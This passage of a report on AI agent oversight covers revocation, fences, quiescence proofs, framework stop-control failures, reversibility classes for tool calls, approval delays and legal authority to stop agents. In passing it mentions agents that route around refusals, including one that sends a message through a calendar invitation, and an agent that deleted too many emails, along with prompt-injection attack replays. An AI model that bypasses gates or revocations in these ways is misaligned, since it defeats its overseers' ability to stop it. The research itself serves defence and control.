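Liu and colleagues tested VERA on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. VERA identified the right set of agents to cut off every time, as expected, because its formula defines the right set. Cutting off the whole branch gave the right set in 35.7% of cases, and cutting off only agents within one organisation did so in 49.0%.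 The latter method missed agents in all 880 cases where the right set crossed an organisational boundary. In a separate speed test with 2,000 agents, computing the set took about 2 milliseconds and verifying the signed proof took about 464 milliseconds.

The workflows ran on real software but with controlled tasks, so the percentages do not show how often firms will run into these errors. The formula also preserves authority as long as one valid source remains. If a firm requires two agents to approve a payment jointly, losing either approval should end the authority, but VERA's formula would preserve it. VERA also does not deliver the revocation to the services that must enforce it, so the exposure window still applies to every agent in the set.

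The search agent that keeps its access may still be working on searches for the purchasing agent. The formula determines which agents keep their authority, but not which of their tasks should continue.

### Ending a session and removing an identity

Revoking a session ends an agent's current access, but the agent can usually log in again because its registration, key and accounts remain. A temporary suspension also blocks new logins until an administrator lifts it. Suspension may be enough if the firm stopped the purchasing agent to correct a spending limit and plans to restart it that afternoon.

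Permanently removing an agent takes more work. The firm has to disable the agent's registration so that nobody can obtain new tokens with the old key. It must also find and remove the accounts, API keys and delegations that the agent has acquired in other systems.

Companies have procedures for revoking employees' access when they leave. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says companies have no equivalent for agents. An agent can therefore keep its access long after its purpose has ended. The Alliance adds that machine identities outnumber human ones by more than 50 to 1 in many enterprises, too many for quarterly access reviews. Short-lived identities would help because they expire even if nobody revokes them. However, an API key that the agent created at another service could remain valid after the agent's identity expires.

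Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM as a possible way to revoke agent identities across systems. An administrator would remove the agent in one place, and SCIM would pass the change to every connected system. Systems not connected through SCIM would not receive the change. The connected systems must enforce it themselves, because SCIM does not authenticate agents or authorise their actions. Deleting an account may also leave its tokens valid at services that check only signatures, so the firm should revoke those tokens separately.

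The firm should keep a record of the removed identity and never give its name to another agent. The firm's logs list the 13:40 payment and the 13:55 email under that name, and anyone who investigates them later will need to know which agent was responsible.

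## Proving that earlier work can no longer take effect

Revoking an agent's credential stops new requests, but a service may still carry out work it accepted earlier. A stricter standard would treat a stop as complete only when someone has shown quiescence, the state in which nothing started under the withdrawn authority can still take effect.

### The case for proof

In the queue example from Zhu and Wang, a controller who relied on the acknowledged cancellation, the revoked token and the ended process would wrongly report a complete stop. A wrong report can do more harm than admitting doubt, because people act on it. Suppose the purchasing firm believes its agent's $48,000 laptop order can no longer go through, and an employee places the order again at 14:30. If the queue releases the old order at 15:00, the firm will have bought the laptops twice.

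In Zhu and Wang's example, the worker program that would process the queued message also has a second, valid authority. Shutting the program down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let it use that authority to finish the withdrawn job. A proof therefore has to trace the authority behind each piece of work, since one program may be doing valid and invalid work at the same time.

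### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Developers usually build a harness from a framework, a library with ready-made controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out an agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. Each test was a tiny workflow with ordinary functions in place of the model, so the result depended only on the framework. Khan logged when each action took effect and compared that with the time of the stop.

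Four kinds of failure appeared. In a "sibling leak", the framework pauses one branch of a step for human approval while another branch goes ahead, so that branch has already acted by the time the person says no. In a "replay", the framework reruns a step after approval and repeats an act from before the pause. A "cancellation orphan" is an act that takes effect after the framework has reported a cancellation, and a "timeout zombie" is one that takes effect after it has reported a timeout.

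| Framework | Act during approval pause | Act repeated on resuming | Act after cancellation | Act after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | No result | Yes | Past the deadline, before the timeout report |
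| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every framework allowed an action to go ahead after cancellation in at least one configuration. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program and which the cancellation did not interrupt. The same tool written as interruptible code stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it. An operator who presses "cancel" cannot see which way the developer wrote the tool.

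The sibling leak is systematic. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, and all 577 acts scheduled in the same step as the approval pause took effect during the pause, while none of the 331 parallel acts scheduled for later steps did. The leak occurs before LangGraph returns control, so a faster human reaction would not prevent it.

How often the leak happens in use depends on how often the model requests the sensitive action and another action in the same turn. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, GPT-4o did so in 14% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash never. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs (18%) leaked. But on τ-bench, an existing set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, and nothing leaked unless an attacker's text triggered it. The 18% rate therefore reflects tasks designed to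 make the leak possible. Orphans and zombies don't require any particular choice by the model, and a collection of 13 public incidents includes cancellation and replay failures.

Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records each finished step so that work can resume after a crash. Temporal eliminated the repeated acts, but a task that never checked in with the engine still took effect after cancellation. When the same task checked in regularly, it stopped, much as the tasks in the *Nexus* experiment did.

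### From the cut to the verdict

Zhu and Wang propose a protocol for establishing quiescence across several companies' systems. It starts from a root, the original source of an agent's authority. Here, the root is the firm's grant to the purchasing agent. Each grant has a version number, and in this example the current grant is version 7.

#### The cut

The controller first records in a permanent ledger that version 7 has ended. From then on, the firm's authorization system no longer issues, extends or delegates anything under version 7. The same entry fixes the lists of systems the shutdown must cover and messages already in transit between them.

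The cut changes only the firm's own ledger. A worker program elsewhere that already holds version 7 authority can still use it, so the shutdown is not yet complete.

#### The fences

Each receiving system then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any act relying on version 7, however late it arrives. The system must apply this rule at the last point where it can still refuse the act. Checking orders only as they enter a queue would miss those already in it.

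*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reaches the same requirement from experiments with agents. Notices and status tools helped the agents respect a revocation, but authority can be revoked after an agent's last check, so the service must check it again when it commits to the act. In all the experiments across services, Santos-Grueiro revoked authority before a service had issued a reservation. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation only in simulated time steps, so the evidence is most limited for cases like the queued laptop order.

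Seconds or minutes pass between the cut and each fence, and an act may get through in that interval. Under the protocol, each system records the fence as an entry in its own log. An act logged before the fence counts as accepted, and the system must issue a receipt for it once the fence is in place. The system rejects any later act. Because the comparison uses a single system's log, it doesn't matter if the firm's and the supplier's clocks disagree.

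#### The inventory

The firm must also find everything that can still carry version 7 authority. Zhu and Wang specify what each kind of service has to supply:

| Carrier of authority | Evidence the service must supply | Gap that prevents certification |
|---|---|---|
| Task running through MCP | Cancellation receipt, final status, account of any sub-tasks, fence | Only a cooperative acknowledgement |
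| Task delegated through A2A | Final status or fence receipt, record of further delegation | No list of sub-tasks |
| Access or refresh token | Record of revocation, maximum delay, closure of tokens derived from it | Unknown derived tokens or a cache that bypasses the check |
| Queued message or timer | Fence at the queue, log without gaps, final receipt for each accepted message | A forgotten timer or a program that reads the queue without a fence |
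| Reservation or prepared payment | Check at the moment of commitment, final receipt or proof that nothing happened | Doubt about whether the payment went through |

Timers are easy to overlook because they can sit idle for months. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) also describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers new work. The paper's remedy is to disable that task before stopping the agent, or to have a trusted replacement take over if the service must keep running. It also requires that agents be unable to alter the records of what they have started, since records that an agent can edit are worthless if somebody has hijacked it.

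#### Messages in transit

Two systems can both have empty message queues while a message travels between them. If the purchasing system reports an empty outbox just after sending an order, and the supplier's system reports an empty inbox just before receiving it, both reports are true, but the order can still take effect.

The protocol gives every message a unique identifier. The sender records that it sent the message, and the receiver records one final outcome: it accepted the message, its fence rejected the message, or the message expired. The books balance when

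S = T = R

where T is the set of version 7 messages listed at the cut, S is the set that the senders recorded and R is the set with a final outcome. The comparison uses identifiers because totals can mislead. If one message went missing and another arrived twice, the totals would still match. An accepted message also adds an item to the receiver's inventory, and the receiver has to account for that item too.

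Computer scientists have studied a related problem since Dijkstra and Scholten's 1980 work on detecting when a distributed computation has finished. They asked whether every program is idle and no message is in transit. An idle system is neither necessary nor sufficient for quiescence, because a program may be busy with work for someone else, and a payment timer may still be running when every program is idle.

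#### The verdict

A verifier collects signed reports from all the listed systems and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Not quiescent:** there is proof that something can still take effect, or that an act got past a fence.
- **Indeterminate:** there is no such proof, but evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- **Quiescent:** every fence is in place, every item in the inventory is closed or accounted for, and the messages balance.

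The verifier checks for them in that sequence, so a single live order determines the result, however many good reports there are. Neither waiting, however long, nor an agent's assurance that it has stopped changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

A "quiescent" verdict covers one grant at one cut and does not undo earlier acts.

### Shared work under a separate authority

VERA, the method for withdrawing delegations, does not specify which tasks a surviving agent should continue. To determine this, Zhu and Wang record, for every task, each set of authorities that would be enough to justify the task and the set it is using now.

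Suppose the firm's rules allow either the purchasing agent or the office manager to order laptops, and both have authorised this order. The sufficient sets are {agent} and {manager}. The order currently relies on the agent's authority, so withdrawing that authority affects it, but the firm can rely on the manager's authority instead. If the rules require both to agree, the only sufficient set is {agent, manager}, and the order loses its justification when the firm withdraws the agent's authority.

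Zhu and Wang call this move a rebind. The new authority must be current, the task must stay exactly the same, and the system must make a fresh authorisation decision under the new authority, so an administrator can't keep an order valid just by changing the name on it. The system makes the switch in a single step and issues a receipt that it cannot reuse for another task.

The search agent from the delegation example works for both the purchasing agent and the budgeting agent. Its searches for the budgeting agent continue uninterrupted. Even with a valid credential, it may continue a search it began for the purchasing agent only if the budgeting agent's authority also covers that search and the system has approved the switch.

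### The laptop order at 15:00

At 14:00 the firm ends version 7. The laptop order stays in the purchasing system's queue, marked with the version that authorised it. Five seconds later the purchasing system installs a fence at the step that sends orders to suppliers. When the timer fires at 15:00, the system checks the order's version and blocks it.

The fence does not depend on the agent's access token, which expires at the same minute. It works even if the purchasing system checked the token only when it accepted the order.

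Other facts would lead to other verdicts:

| Facts about the order | Verdict, if everything else is closed |
|---|---|
| The purchasing system installed its fence at 14:00:05 and rejects the order | Quiescent |
| It installed the fence at 15:05, after sending the order, and issued a receipt | Quiescent |
| The order is still in the queue and the system has no fence | Not quiescent |
| The supplier may already hold the order and offers no way to check | Indeterminate |

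In the second row, the firm gets both its certificate and the laptops. The protocol guarantees that nothing more will happen after the fence, but it sets no deadline for installing one. A standard would therefore also need a maximum time between the cut and the last fence, because one that required only the certificate would accept a fence installed an hour late.

### Seventeen cases and a separate checker

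Zhu and Wang implemented the protocol and tested it in 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program scheduled an action before the controller intervened, acknowledged the cancellation, and then attempted the action anyway.

| Intervention | Result of the late act |
|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Cancellation and cut | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, cut and fence | Rejected in 2 of 2 |

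The worker and the order of events were the same each time, so the fence explains the difference. The fence also held in one case where the system restarted and another where a program used an outdated copy of the ledger. When a system lacked a fence or provided no information, the verdict was "indeterminate". All 17 outcomes matched the ones Zhu and Wang had registered.

They then wrote a separate program to check the records of each run. It shares no code with the first program and gave the same result in all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that they had falsified. They had recalculated the checksums after each change, so the checker could catch these records only by detecting events that broke the rules.

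A suite of 17 cases can show that the design is workable and that the program follows it in the cases its designers thought of. It doesn't measure reliability, because the cases don't come from real shutdowns. The same people wrote the protocol, the cases and the checker, so a mistaken assumption could affect all three. The tests involved no network, outside company or payment, and each "act" was an entry in a local file.

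Zhu and Wang also prove mathematically that the verifier never falsely certifies quiescence. Unlike the 17 cases, the proof covers every possible run, but it depends on nine assumptions, including that the inventory is complete, that each receiving system enforces its fence, and that nobody has forged the evidence. In an actual deployment, the hard part is establishing that these assumptions hold.

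### Revocations that arrive but do nothing

Even a well-run revocation service can mistake delivery for enforcement. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation (C0).
2. The sender queues a signed message about it (C1).
3. The receiver acknowledges the message (C2).
4. The receiver verifies and stores it (C3).
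5. Every gateway, meaning an enforcement point in front of a tool, installs the denial and issues a receipt (C4).
6. No forbidden act takes effect at any gateway during a set observation period (C5).

Their main experiment used 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways and two receivers, each serving four gateways. An identity server sent the revocation to both receivers, which acknowledged and stored it, but the experimenters had blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. Of 225 later calls, 112 went through and changed a file or a database. This happened in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of servers. No calls went through when the connection was open.

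The experimenters fixed the 49.8% in advance by assigning exactly 112 calls to the blocked gateways, so it is not a natural failure rate. The experiment shows that a revocation can reach stage C3 everywhere and still have no effect at half the gateways.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a live GPT-4.1 mini agent on ten file and database tasks, revoking its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 later calls. When it reached only storage, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes. The agent probably made fewer calls in the first condition because it gave up after being refused.

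*Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026), a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, would build this distinction into system records. It separates the receipt of a stop instruction from its enforcement and from the observed result. If one instruction must reach eight enforcement points, the operator must account for eight deliveries. The draft also warns that a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the instruction failed to arrive.

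During the observation period in Liu and colleagues' final stage, somebody checks the files and databases directly, so a gateway that reports a denial but lets the call through will fail. However, the verdict covers only the listed gateways, the expected calls and the chosen period. A firm that watched until 14:30 would learn nothing about an order due at 15:00. A "quiescent" verdict has no end date because the fences stay in place, but it depends on them working. A firm could use observation to test its fences and then rely on them after it stops watching.

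Someone also has to judge the evidence once it is collected. Zhu and Wang cite Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note on decommissioning agents, as the complement to their own work. They say Lee's method, Bounded Agent Closure, sorts evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and checks it against a declared specification of what closure requires, but doesn't perform the shutdown. Treating commitments separately suits the purchasing agent, whose accepted offer stays open after all its credentials and processes have been removed.

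### Services that cannot give evidence

Some services offer outsiders no fence, no query for the final state, no guaranteed expiry and no final receipt. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can certify quiescence when the withdrawn authority may have reached such a service.

The argument compares a case where the supplier's system holds nothing from the agent with one where it holds an order that it will process tonight. The system gives the same responses in both cases, so a verifier has the same evidence and must give the same verdict. Certifying quiescence would be wrong in the second case, and refusing would withhold a correct certificate in the first. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the missing fact is on a machine the verifier cannot examine. The only sound verdict is "indeterminate" until the supplier provides more information or the firm finds another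 way to close the path.

Critics can fairly object that this describes much of what an agent deals with. An ordinary web shop has no reason to install a fence for a stranger's agent. MCP and A2A provide only cooperative cancellation. Zhu and Wang tested no outside service and do not claim that any meets their requirements. If most shutdowns end in "indeterminate", staff may start to ignore the verdict.

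The objection is weaker for systems that the firm controls. The laptop order is in the firm's own queue, where it can install a fence without anyone's permission. For acts bound for other companies, the firm can put a gate at its own boundary. Khan built one called SoundGate, which holds an act while approval is pending, drops it if the person says no, blocks repeats and fences off a cancelled run. In tests on all six frameworks, it stopped every failure Khan had measured. It added about one millisecond to each change and refused no legitimate change in the τ-bench tasks. These results are Khan's own, and they hold only if every act passes through the gate. An agent can bypass the gate if it has another path to the outside, such as a file it shares with a second program. The gate also cannot stop an order that a supplier already holds.

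Expiry is probably the easiest evidence to obtain for those orders. A supplier that releases unconfirmed reservations after 24 hours already offers something close to it. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as proof if the service enforces it, the clock is trustworthy and the time limit covers any work derived from the reservation. The firm would have to wait a day for its certificate, but the supplier would not have to build anything. If a supplier's reservations don't expire, an "indeterminate" verdict at least shows which supplier an employee should telephone.

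A service missing from the inventory is more dangerous than an uncooperative one on the list. Suppose the purchasing agent opened an account at an auction site and set an automatic bid, and nobody recorded it. All the listed systems would return good reports, and the verifier would certify quiescence while the bid was still live. Zhu and Wang exclude unlisted paths from their proof and leave finding them to an audit. A firm can avoid the problem if its agent has a few known tools and sends all its network traffic through a gate. It can't be sure of this with an agent that can browse the web freely and open accounts anywhere. A standard could therefore reasonably require proof of quiescence for the first kind of agent but not the second.

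## Delaying or blocking acts that cannot be undone

A standard could require a check, a person's approval or a wait just before an irreversible act takes effect. The purchasing firm lost its $4,800 payment and its price list before anyone decided to stop the agent, so a faster stop would not have saved them, and a certificate of quiescence would not recover them.

An agent can finish an act in seconds, while a person may need minutes or days to notice a mistake, so people usually stop the agent after the act is done. Waiting also does less harm than acting wrongly, because a delayed email can still be sent. Pre-action authorization already checks each tool call, but it only checks whether the agent has permission. The agent in Anthropic's example had permission and still deleted too many emails.

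### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort an agent's tool calls by what it would take to recover from them.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
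| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Creating a database table that a later command can remove | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that holds an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without a person's authorisation |

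R1 has the strictest conditions: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the principal must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unrecognised call counts as R4. A firm can lower some edits to R1 by saving a copy first, but if the save fails, the call returns to its original class. A firm cannot lower the class of a disclosure this way.

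By default, the gate prompts a person for approval before any R2, R3 or R4 call. It leaves R0 and R1 calls to the harness's existing permission settings. Once the agent has read any data, a further rule, the session guard, treats every call that could send data out as R4 unless the firm has approved the destination. Fetching a web page can count as such a call, because the request itself can carry data to the site.

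### Comparison with existing tool labels

MCP tools can already carry hints about whether they only read data, whether they can destroy it and whether they interact with outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers and found comparable hints for 481. For 118 of these (24.5%), translating the hints into their classes gave a different result from their own classification, with a higher class for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. No combination of hints translates into their class R2, because the hints do not cover compensation.

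For 61 tools, the difference between the hints and the new labels changed whether the gate would require a person's approval. Based on the hints, it would have let 20 tools run without the approval they need under the new labels, and required approval for 41 that don't need it. Ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible had hints marking them as read-only.

These figures measure disagreement rather than error, because the new labels are drafts written with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of these labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and rated 148. Only 75 of the ratings matched the draft label, and 67 were higher. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, only one kept that label. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen a change and who could reverse it, and the answers depend on how a firm uses the tool. A standard could define the five classes,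 but firms would probably have to classify their own tools.

### Replaying recorded actions

Waghmare and Sufi estimated what the gate would catch by applying it to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents with hostile instructions planted in their data, and τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. Attacks had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of those successes to a particular action.

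| Rule | Attack actions held for approval | Approval requests in 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity acts | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask before writes but not reads | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility classes with session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made only nine more approval requests. All 11 depend on treating web retrieval as a possible leak. If web retrieval counts as ordinary reading, the guard catches 18 attack actions, the same as the read/write rule. The replay also can't show whether a person would have refused a request or what the agent would have done next.

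The gate would have interrupted most ordinary work. Of the 770 attack-free runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

### When undoing an act destroys later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undo procedures restore what they should. In one test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed it too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's edit worked in all four cases where the agent and the second writer had changed different paragraphs. When they had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged.

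Tests with Git, which records successive versions of code, had similar results. The documented undo for a commit (a saved version) normally worked, but it lost the record of an unfinished merge. If a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the undo removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting the agent's new table also deleted a row that someone else had since added to it, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

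Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on the browser and the type of text field. Reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three.

The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, with two or four variants of each, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also tested only sequential edits, not simultaneous ones. Still, the tests show that an act can become harder to undo with time. An edit that is R1 at 13:40 may no longer be R1 at 14:00 if a colleague has built on it. A standard should therefore require a firm that calls an act reversible to state how long it stays reversible, and to test undoing it after someone else has made changes.

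### Checking authority when the act takes effect

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro calls the second check of authority, made when an act takes effect, commit-time authorization. The receiving service confirms that:

- the approval is still valid
- the facts behind it have not changed
- any earlier steps it depends on are complete
- the act is exactly the one approved
- nobody has cancelled the line of work it belongs to.

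All the evidence that a service checks before allowing an act must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a record. The record then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but withdraws this second approval. A service that checked each item separately would find an approval still in force (the first) and a current version number (from the second), so it would allow the change even though no valid approval covers version 8. The check and the act must also form one indivisible step, or the approval could be revoked between them.

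Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script after a person had approved it.

Tests on LangChain, a framework for building agents, showed the same weakness. When the relevant facts changed while a request was waiting for approval, unmodified LangChain still carried out all 28 affected writes. With the second check, it carried out none. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have stopped the write.

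A refusal need not end the task. In coding tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the service refused to publish code to a live system after its owner had silently withdrawn approval. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent used its separate permission to publish to a test system instead. The task's instructions named this fallback, so the agents did not have to find it themselves.

The method added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds. It is harder to apply when one service holds the approval and another carries out the act. The first service then issues a single-use reservation, which can survive a revocation until it expires. The longest it can remain usable is

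reservation lifetime + 2 × maximum clock error

so a 10-second reservation with clocks accurate to 0.01 seconds could still take effect 10.02 seconds after issue. As Zhu and Wang point out, commit-time authorization decides whether one act may go ahead, whereas quiescence covers everything under a withdrawn authority.

The agent may have had permission for both the 13:40 payment and the 13:55 email, in which case both would have passed this check. Commit-time authorization catches an act whose approval has lapsed or never covered it, but not a mistaken act that is still properly authorized.

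### The act-finality draft

*Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)* (Das, 2026) proposes checking the content of an act as well as the authority behind it. Any output that could affect the outside world begins as a "candidate act" with no effect. A protected program checks the act's sources, factual claims and likely consequences before issuing a single-use permit, which the receiving system must verify. In the strictest version, the receiving system cannot complete the act without something that only the permit supplies.

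The design can also tie a person's approval to the act's exact content, its predicted consequence and the time of approval. An ordinary click on "approve" may be out of date or apply to a different act from the one the agent then carries out.

The document has no standing as a standard. An individual submitted it, not an IETF working group, and its status text says to cite it only as "work in progress". It expires on 13 March 2027. Das also lists related patent applications, which a standards body would have to consider before adopting the design.

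Das gives no figure for the delay the checks would add, and has no solution for plans whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together. The system must refuse new acts whenever the checking program is unavailable, so an attacker could halt legitimate work by overloading that program. Das argues that letting acts through unchecked would be worse.

### A mandatory delay

A delay gives the principal time to stop an act that would pass every automatic check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger adds a block of entries every 12 seconds, and an entry becomes final only some blocks after it is submitted.

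Alice owns a trading agent. Any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. The agent submits a $50,000 trade at block 0, and Alice revokes its authority at block 5. The revocation becomes final at about block 25, so when the ledger checks the agent's authority again at block 64, it rejects the trade. If Alice had waited until block 50, her revocation would have become final at about block 70, too late to be sure of stopping the trade.

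Ramil and colleagues require the delay to be longer than a revocation takes to become final. That is enough only if Alice revokes as soon as the agent submits the trade, and she has to notice the problem first. Let D be the delay, T₁ the time from submission until someone decides to revoke, and T₂ the exposure window at the service that would carry out the act. The revocation is in force at T₁ + T₂ and the act takes effect at D, so the revocation comes first only if

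D > T₁ + T₂

If the delay is 64 blocks and revocation takes 20, Alice has fewer than 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, to notice and decide. The firm should use worst-case times, since a delay based on averages would be too short in many of the slower cases.

Detection time is usually harder to limit. Alice acted on an alert based on her agent's response times over a 30-day window, and Ramil and colleagues concede that a long window delays detection. Delaying an act by 13 minutes does little good if the warning takes a week to arrive, so a person or a monitoring program should examine the held act itself.

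*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests notifying the user of medium-risk acts and allowing, for example, 30 seconds to cancel. If the user could cancel only through a revocation that took 30 seconds, they would have no time to read the notice. A button that cancels the held act directly would make T₂ almost zero.

A mandatory delay also differs from an approval requirement in that the act goes ahead if nobody responds. A delay therefore suits acts that are usually fine, while approval suits those that could do serious harm.

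### Slower work, tired reviewers and wrong labels

Delays add up when each act depends on the result of the one before. Three such acts, each with a 30-minute wait, would take at least 90 minutes, and a supplier's offer might expire in that time. Limiting the delay to large transactions helps, but Alice's agent could avoid it by splitting the $50,000 trade into five trades of exactly $10,000. The threshold should therefore apply to the running total of the agent's trades.

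Approval requests take up reviewers' attention. In the replay, the gate sent about 1.57 requests per attack-free run, so a firm with 200 similar runs a day would get about 315. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that by the three-hundredth routine approval, a tired reviewer is likely to approve a malicious act. If so, a guard that sends fewer requests can be safer than one that sends a request for every act.

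*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that user review contributed to the reported problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

One remedy is to improve the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an act is recoverable, and the reversibility classes could supply that information. Another remedy is to approve a whole plan at once, though most of the 15 systems covered by *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask about single commands or calls. Approving a plan means fewer interruptions but broader approval. Commit-time authorization can work with plan approval only if the plan's recorded scope is precise enough to check each act against.

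Firms can also change who reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing people who don't benefit from the output they approve. In the purchasing firm, that would rule out the employee waiting for the laptops.

Users who approve fewer acts manually do not necessarily oversee their agents less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more acts automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This favours delaying routine acts over requesting approval for each one, because a delay lets an experienced user step in without answering every request.

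An act classified too low goes through without review, while one classified too high gives the reviewer another unnecessary request. Treating unknown calls as R4 avoids the first error but causes more of the second. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents may look for another route after a refusal, so a single tool classified too low can let an agent bypass a gate that covers the others correctly. That route can be unexpected, as in Anthropic's example of an agent sending a message through a calendar invitation.

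Given these drawbacks, a standard would do better to require a person's approval for a narrow group of acts, such as disclosures to outsiders and permanent deletions. For expensive but partly reversible acts, it could require a delay and a second check of authority.

### The purchasing agent behind a gate

If the firm had used the default gate with commit-time authorization, each act in the example would have gone through a different check. The classes below are estimates because the example omits details such as the supplier's refund terms.

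| Act | Likely class | What the gate would have done |
|---|---|---|
| $4,800 payment at 13:40 | R2 or higher, depending on whether a refund is available | Asked a person before paying |
| Price list emailed at 13:55 | R4 | Asked a person before sending |
| Acceptance of the supplier's offer | R2 if paying the $6,000 fee ends the matter | Asked a person before accepting |
| Price searches | R0 | Let them run, unless the session guard treated them as a possible leak |
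| Laptop order due at 15:00 | R2 or higher | Asked before the agent placed it, then blocked it at 15:00 |

The person might still have approved everything. The payment was for an invoice and may have looked routine. The email would have looked routine too if the prompt showed only the recipient and subject line and didn't show that the attachment named 300 customers.

The firm stopped the agent 20 minutes after the payment and five minutes after the email. With a revocation time of 30 seconds, a delay would have needed to exceed 20.5 minutes to stop the payment and 5.5 minutes to stop the email. A 15-minute delay would have kept the price list inside the firm but let the payment through. The laptop order's hour in the queue already served as a delay.

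These figures apply only if the firm would have stopped the agent at 14:00 anyway. If the firm acted only because the supplier rang to ask about the customer names, delaying the email would also have delayed the warning. The list would then have gone out when the delay ended, unless someone had opened the attachment first.

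## Giving someone the legal power to stop an agent

Revocation, fences and gates work only if somebody has the right to use them and knows when to do so. The purchasing firm could stop its agent at 14:00 because the agent was its own. A supplier who noticed the customer names at 13:56 could only have telephoned the firm. The company that runs the model could have cut the agent off but had no reason to suspect a problem, and a public authority would first have needed a law that let it act.

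In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that stopping a machine is a legal and institutional practice, and that the off switch is only one part of it.

His simplest example is an escalator. In February 2026, a man fell at a station near Boston and the steps caught his shirt. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove the campaign caused the faster response, but the first shows that a working switch within everyone's reach may not be enough.

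### Four questions about a stop

Perez divides the problem into four questions:

- **Technical affordances:** what can someone interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- **Interruption authority:** who may stop the system, and who may contest the stop?
- **Epistemic triggers:** what evidence justifies a stop?
- **Epistemic standing:** whose knowledge counts in that decision?

An escalator has a stop button that anyone may press, and people can see the danger without training. With an AI agent, the means of stopping it, the authority to do so and the ability to recognise danger are spread over several organisations. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent. In the table, the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use.

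| Site | Who usually controls it | What a stop there leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions the harness has already received |
| Connections to tools and services | Deployer | A harness that may retry or find another tool |
| The server that runs the harness | Deployer or cloud operator | A harness that someone can restart elsewhere |
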